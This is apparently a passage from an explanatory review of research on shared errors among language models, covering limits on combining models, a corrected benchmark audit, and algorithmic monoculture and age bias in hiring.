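The correlations between pairs also leave out how the errors of three or more models combine. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this with an example of three models. In terms of four questions, their errors could fall in either of these ways:

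| | Models that are wrong, pattern 1 | Models that are wrong, pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | none | X, Y and Z |
| Question 2 | X and Y | X |
| Question 3 | X and Z | Y |
| Question 4 | Y and Z | Z |
| Majority vote is right on | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| At least one model is right on | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

In both patterns, each model misses half the questions, and any two models both miss exactly one in four, as unrelated models would on average. The error correlations are therefore all zero, and the effective number of votes is three. But the majority vote is right on one question in pattern 1 and on three in pattern 2. Finding out whether a vote will help requires running it on questions with known answers.

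### The ceiling on combining models

The last row of the table limits the accuracy of any system that passes on one of its models' answers, such as a vote or a router (a program that picks a model for each question). If every model is wrong, the system must be wrong too. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − *β*, where *β* is Chen's symbol for the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A and B are both wrong on 15 questions in 100, so their limit is 85%. The limit doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer.

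Chen measured *β* in a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In the June 2026 version of the paper, he reported that all 67 failed 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with free-form answers. That gave a *β* of 5.2% and a ceiling of 94.8%.

Chen also compared results on GPQA Diamond questions with and without the answer options. With the options, every question had at least one correct answer from the 52 models tested. Without them, all 18 models tested got the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%) wrong. Only 11 models were tested on both versions. Chen concluded that the format of the questions, not their subject, determines whether all the models fail together. This seems plausible, because when many models choose among four options, at least one will often guess right.

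Almost all of this turned out to be an artifact of the evaluation. In September 2026, Chen published a correction on the project's page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). An audit had found that 16 of the 17 failures on MATH-500 were grading defects and the other was an answer that had been cut short. In some cases, the reference answer was in a form such as "x=5" that no response could match. The corrected count is 0 of 330.

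The difference between the GPQA formats disappeared too. Most of the 10 questions were impossible to answer without their options. On each of 54 questions that do make sense without them, at least one model was right in both formats. A panel of five language models graded the answers by majority vote, and the result depends somewhat on this grading. If all five had to accept an answer, every model would fail on 4 of the 54 free-response questions.

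The corrected data contain only one question that every model got wrong. It was among the 124 from MMLU-Pro, and reviewers (human or otherwise) who didn't know the results judged it ambiguous. The samples are too small to rule out such questions. Finding none in 330 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and finding none in 54 with a rate of up to about 7%.

Combining models may add little even when the ceiling is high. On MATH-500, the best single model now scores 98.8%, so even a perfect router could add at most 1.2 points. On harder tests the possible gain is larger, but a system must be able to tell which of the 67 models to trust on each question to achieve it. In the June version, Chen trained a router to do this. It achieved about 9% of the possible gain, an improvement not distinguishable from zero.

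Chen tested simple majority voting by forming every possible panel of three from 15 models and comparing each panel's vote with the answers of its best member. The vote was 10 points less accurate on average on hard questions, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one, and 2 points less accurate on easy questions.

Combining different models did help when they were about equally accurate. Chen compared panels of three such models with three answers from the best model in each panel. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 across the different models, equivalent to 1.6 independent votes, and 0.80 across the repeated answers, equivalent to 1.2. The mixed panels' combined answers were 2.7 points more accurate on average than the combined repeated answers, but the gain on MATH-500 was smaller and not statistically significant.

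These comparisons also predate the audit. When no response can match an answer key, a panel and its best member are both marked wrong, so such defects shouldn't have produced the differences. Other grading errors could have affected those differences.

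## Do shared errors show an algorithmic monoculture?

Shared errors on benchmarks alone don't show a harmful monoculture, because benchmark answers don't decide who gets a job or a loan. A monoculture can cause that kind of harm only if many organizations use similar models for the same kind of decision and several of those organizations evaluate the same people.

Researchers have mostly studied this in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms, and that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used a single vendor, HireVue, in May 2023. These figures cover many kinds of software, and there seems to be no good count of how many employers let a language model decide, or which model they use.

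Hiring also has no answer key. If ten employers all reject someone, they may all have made the same mistake, or that person may be a poor fit for all ten jobs.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that an algorithmic monoculture can do damage even without a rare shock, such as the new crop disease that endangers a monoculture in farming. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one candidate each from the same pool. Each firm can use its own algorithm or a more accurate one that is available to both. Under certain assumptions, the shared algorithm can be just accurate enough that each firm prefers it whatever the other does, yet the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had used their own algorithms.

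A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one candidate is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. Each firm's own algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and the two algorithms' mistakes are unrelated. The shared algorithm does so 80% of the time. Whenever an algorithm misjudges the outstanding candidate, it ranks them last. A firm's chance of hiring that candidate is then:

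| | Other firm uses its own algorithm | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own algorithm | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 56% | 40% |

The shared algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it. The firm that hires second then misses the outstanding candidate whenever the first does, so the candidate gets a job 80% of the time. If both firms had kept their own algorithms, the figure would have been 84%, because the second firm would have found the candidate in 60% of the cases that the first firm missed.

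This advantage depends on the firms' own algorithms making independent errors. If those errors instead had a correlation of 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel of nine judges, both firms would miss the outstanding candidate about 25% of the time. The candidate would then get a job only about 75% of the time, less often than with the shared algorithm. Evidence that different language models make the same mistakes therefore suggests that firms with different models are closer to a monoculture than they appear, but also that they would lose less by all switching to one model.

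### Shared data and shared base models

In their 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues look at monoculture from the applicant's side. They use the term outcome homogenization for the tendency of the same people to get a bad outcome from every system they deal with. They measure it as

(share of people for whom every system fails) / (failure rate of system 1 × failure rate of system 2 × …).

A value of 1 is what independent systems would produce. The same calculation gave 2.5 for models A and B in the earlier example.

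Bommasani and colleagues expected systems with common components to fail the same people more often. To test this for training data, they trained simple classifiers on records of German credit contracts and on US census data. With the census data, three separate classifiers predicted whether a person had a job, what their income was relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The researchers compared classifiers that all learned from the same people's records with classifiers that each learned from a separate sample of the same size.

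Classifiers trained on the same records generally failed on the same people more often than classifiers trained on different samples. Error rates were almost the same in both cases, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. But the difference disappeared as the samples grew, because two large samples from one population are much alike. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, so whether they share errors probably depends on whether their developers use different kinds of sources. This experiment didn't vary the kind of source.

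Bommasani and colleagues found mixed results for shared base models, which they call foundation models. In one experiment, networks classified photos of celebrities by whether the person was wearing earrings or a necklace. Some were adapted from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text from the web, while others were trained on the celebrity photos alone. Contrary to expectation, the networks without CLIP failed on the same people most often. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned quirks of the photo collection, which CLIP's broader training helped the others avoid.

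Failures also coincided more when the researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output than when they fine-tuned the whole network. They found the same with a language model, RoBERTa. But every system in that experiment started from RoBERTa, so the results don't show how often failures would have coincided without a shared base model.

These results are compatible with the strong agreement among adaptations of Qwen and Llama on Hugging Face's leaderboard, because those models answered the same questions, whereas Bommasani and colleagues adapted each base model to different tasks.

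### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues used their 20 models' ratings of 60 résumés to simulate a job market. In the first part of the simulation, all firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the top quarter of its own ranking. Kim and colleagues counted the applicants who got no interview anywhere, under five ways for firms to rank applicants:

- All firms use the same model.
- Each firm uses a random model from one company.
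- Each firm uses one of the latest models from the five companies.
- Each firm uses a random model from the full set of 20.
- Each firm ranks applicants at random, without a model.

If all firms use the same model, they all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other three-quarters get no interview. If *n* firms rank at random, the expected share without an interview is 0.75ⁿ, which is 0.3% for 20 firms. When 20 firms each used a random model, about 20% of applicants still got no interview, roughly the share expected with five or six firms ranking at random. The share was somewhat higher when firms used one company's models or the latest ones, but these differences were small compared with the effect of using a single model.

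Differences in fit must explain part of this, because the résumés come from three fields but everyone in a market competes for the same job. If a fifth of the applicants were clearly unsuitable and the firms chose independently among the rest, about 20% would get no interview, as in the simulation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable for this reason. They had human ratings for half of the résumés but didn't take those ratings into account when calculating the exclusion rate.

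The 0.3% figure therefore comes from a null model in which all applicants are equally suitable. Estimates of monoculture depend heavily on the null model, as Jo and colleagues showed for benchmark questions. The simulation shows that using many different models doesn't make their decisions independent, but it doesn't show how many of the applicants left out deserved an interview.

### The same applicant with a different age

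In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) come closer to separating shared bias from fit. They tested ten open models from ten developers, before and after post-training. Each model read a job advertisement and two applicants' profiles, and chose one applicant to call back. The jobs covered 76 occupations.

For each pair, Bone and colleagues made eight versions of one applicant. They changed the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and the graduation date to imply an age under 35 or over 45. The applicant's skills and experience stayed the same. Each model judged every version 20 times, with the order of the two profiles reversed half the time.

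They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. If each model independently favored one of the two applicants with equal probability, this would happen about 1% of the time. The actual rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% after post-training.

Most of that increase may reflect greater accuracy. The post-trained models were better at choosing applicants whose skills and qualifications matched the job, so they also agreed more often. Ten perfectly accurate models would choose the same applicant in every pair, and the other applicant would always count as "excluded".

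Fit is a much weaker explanation for differences between versions of the same applicant. The post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than the base models to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in this direction. After post-training, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. An employer who switched from one of these models to another would often get the same bias.

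The models may have been reacting to something other than age itself. Someone over 45 with the same work history as a 30-year-old may seem to have had a slower career. Even if so, most of the models learned to penalize that apparent slowness during post-training.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate versions of its Olmo models, which allowed Bone and colleagues to trace the bias to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example responses. The same stage produced the largest improvement in judging applicants' qualifications, so a developer who skipped it to avoid the bias would lose that improvement. All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

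### Why few people fail with every model

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar to one another, but people rarely got an unfavorable decision from all of them. Changing the prompt made even a single model's predictions more varied.

Differences in study design could explain much of the contrast with Kim and colleagues' 20%. If exclusion means that every model decides against someone, adding models can lower the rate but not raise it, and 50 models give a person many more chances of a favorable decision than 20 do. Gorecki and Hardt also included open models as small as 1 billion weights. Very small models often make erratic mistakes, and one erratic approval is enough to keep someone from counting as excluded.

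The firms in Kim and colleagues' study all had to reject three-quarters of applicants, however good the applicants were, whereas a model in a prediction task can give everyone a favorable result if it rates them all as deserving one. Bone and colleagues also made exclusion easier to find, because they used only ten models and allowed one to disagree.

Few people may therefore fail with every model in existence, while many more fail with every model they encounter. A job applicant, for example, doesn't apply to 50 firms that each use a different model, and can't choose the prompt.

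### Rejections by one vendor's software

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found this pattern in real hiring decisions. They obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers, made from 2018 to 2022, from pymetrics, a company whose software recommends or rejects applicants based on how they play online games. The software does not use language models. For its clients, pymetrics trained classifiers to distinguish current employees in a role from other people who had played the games, and many positions shared a classifier.

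Of the applicants who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four. Of those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% from all ten. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if every position had that rate and the decisions were independent, about 1 in 6,000 applicants to ten positions would be rejected from all ten. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate in their baseline and still found significantly more repeated rejections than independent decisions would produce.

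They also had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models, or 11%. But applicants can't apply everywhere. When the researchers simulated applications to a plausible range of jobs, an applicant had to apply to 25 jobs to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

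Similar algorithms are only part of the explanation. The company stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so someone who played badly once had the same bad results in every application during that period. Even employers with completely different models would have been using those same results.

For comparison, the researchers analyzed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections were about as common in that experiment as independent decisions would produce. The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems that reliance on one vendor caused the excess at pymetrics, because the economists had deliberately made the fictional applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some of the repeated rejections at pymetrics would probably have occurred with unrelated vendors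 too.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper with Kleinberg.) Their main point is that a shared algorithm changes who is left without a job but not how many people are. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten will be left out whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, because a firm that can't get its first choice hires someone further down the list.

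Sharing an algorithm may not change a person's chances of being hired. Suppose that two firms hire one person each from three candidates, and that nothing is known about how the algorithms rank them. With one shared ranking, a candidate misses out only if ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible orders, or one in three. With two separate rankings, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, which is also one in three.

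One reply is that a monoculture will leave out the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that separate algorithms can do this too. If firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire A and C again, and B is still unemployed.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of both papers led by Bommasani, offers another reply. She argues that getting past the algorithm to a human recruiter is an opportunity in itself, and that a monoculture can reduce the number of people who have it. Hedden and Raghavan think this opportunity is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

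Their argument doesn't settle whether a shared bias is harmful. They accept that a monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole group if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group. The bias against older applicants that Bone and colleagues found is far milder. But since most of their models were biased in the same direction, choosing separate models might not protect older applicants much.

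Kim and colleagues' simulation supports the point about fixed jobs. In its second part, 60 applicants compete for 30 jobs, one at each firm. The market settles on a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. Half of the applicants go without a job whichever models the firms use, so the simulation measures who gets hired and where.

Among the markets that used language models, firms did best with the latest ones. The applicants whom people had rated highest were most likely to get jobs in these markets, even though the latest models' ratings were more correlated than those of models chosen at random, so accuracy mattered more than variety. Firms did worst when they all used the same model, but Kim and colleagues picked that model at random. They didn't test a market in which every firm used the most accurate model, which might have done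 much better.

The applicants who were hired did best when all firms used the same model. If two firms both rank someone first, that person gets two offers and can take the better one. If the firms disagree, two people get one offer each, and either may end up at the firm they like less.

A shared model also made applying widely less important. With random rankings, someone who applied to all 30 firms was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one. With a shared model, they were only about twice as likely, because further applications mostly brought the same result. Hedden and Raghavan see this as a possible advantage, since people who are able to send many applications tend to be better off.

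### The case for combining algorithms

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously a different objection, that a single algorithm wastes information. If ten firms judge candidates separately, a good candidate whom one firm underrates may impress another. To address this, they propose an ensemble, a shared algorithm that averages the judgments of all the separate algorithms.

They simulated this with 1,000 candidates whose true quality had a standard deviation of 1. Each algorithm's estimate of a candidate's quality had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ensemble led to the best hires, separate algorithms led to hires that were nearly as good, and a single ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse. The separate algorithms together have as much information as the ensemble, but each firm uses only its own part.

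The simulation assumes that the algorithms' errors are independent. The average of nine independent estimates would have an error of 0.17, compared with 0.5 for a single estimate. With the correlation of 0.39 from Kohli's panel, the error would be 0.34, so an ensemble of language models would gain much less from averaging. The panel's majority vote was hardly more accurate than its best member. Hedden and Raghavan recognize that algorithms are likely to make correlated errors, but they mainly use this to argue against separate algorithms, because correlation also reduces their advantage over a single algorithm.

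An ensemble may also be impractical. Someone would have to build the separate algorithms and collect the different data that each one needs. If every firm can use the combined result, few have a reason to pay for their own part of it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a firm can gain an advantage by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks, so a bad monoculture shouldn't last. They cite a theoretical result that if firms can choose freely between shared and independent algorithms, the best achievable outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. This allows a loss of up to half of the best achievable outcome, although Hedden and Raghavan expect the loss to be much smaller in most cases.

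Perhaps the most compelling objection, in Hedden and Raghavan's view, concerns learning over time. If a shared algorithm underrates someone because of a few unlucky early results, no firm hires that person, so the algorithm never gets the evidence that would correct it. With separate algorithms, another firm may hire the person. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates. Separate algorithms led to better hires than a single ordinary algorithm and produced better information about which candidates were good. An ensemble led to even better hires than separate algorithms did, and produced about equally good information.

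The reply to the worry about exclusion works only where opportunities are scarce and nobody can take more than one. Hedden and Raghavan give film awards as a counterexample, since every jury can choose the same actor. The reply also fails for many uses of chatbots. If several models give patients the same wrong advice about a drug, one patient's bad advice doesn't leave better advice for somebody else. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Shared errors could do harm in such areas even if a monoculture in hiring turns out to be fairly benign.

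### Similar answers when no answer is wrong

Models can also give similar responses to prompts that have no right answer. Ten people asked for a metaphor about time might write ten different ones, while ten language models may all produce something similar (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied this with 26,000 open-ended requests from real users, such as requests for ideas. They found that a model often repeats itself when given the same request again, and different models also give strikingly similar responses. They worry that people who keep reading such responses may come to think more alike.

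Similar writing across models is a kind of monoculture, but it isn't evidence of shared errors. If two models both compare time to a river, neither has made a mistake, so measures such as the both-wrong agreement rate don't apply. Similar writing also doesn't reliably indicate similar mistakes, since Tieman and Markou found only a weak connection between the two. Two models could therefore produce the same metaphors and still be useful for checking each other's facts.

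Open-ended work creates a different problem for models that act as judges. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each example and found that the models' scores matched people's ratings less well when people disagreed about which response they preferred, even if the responses were of similar overall quality. A panel of such judges might agree on a winner where people's tastes differ, and there would be no answer key to check its choice against.
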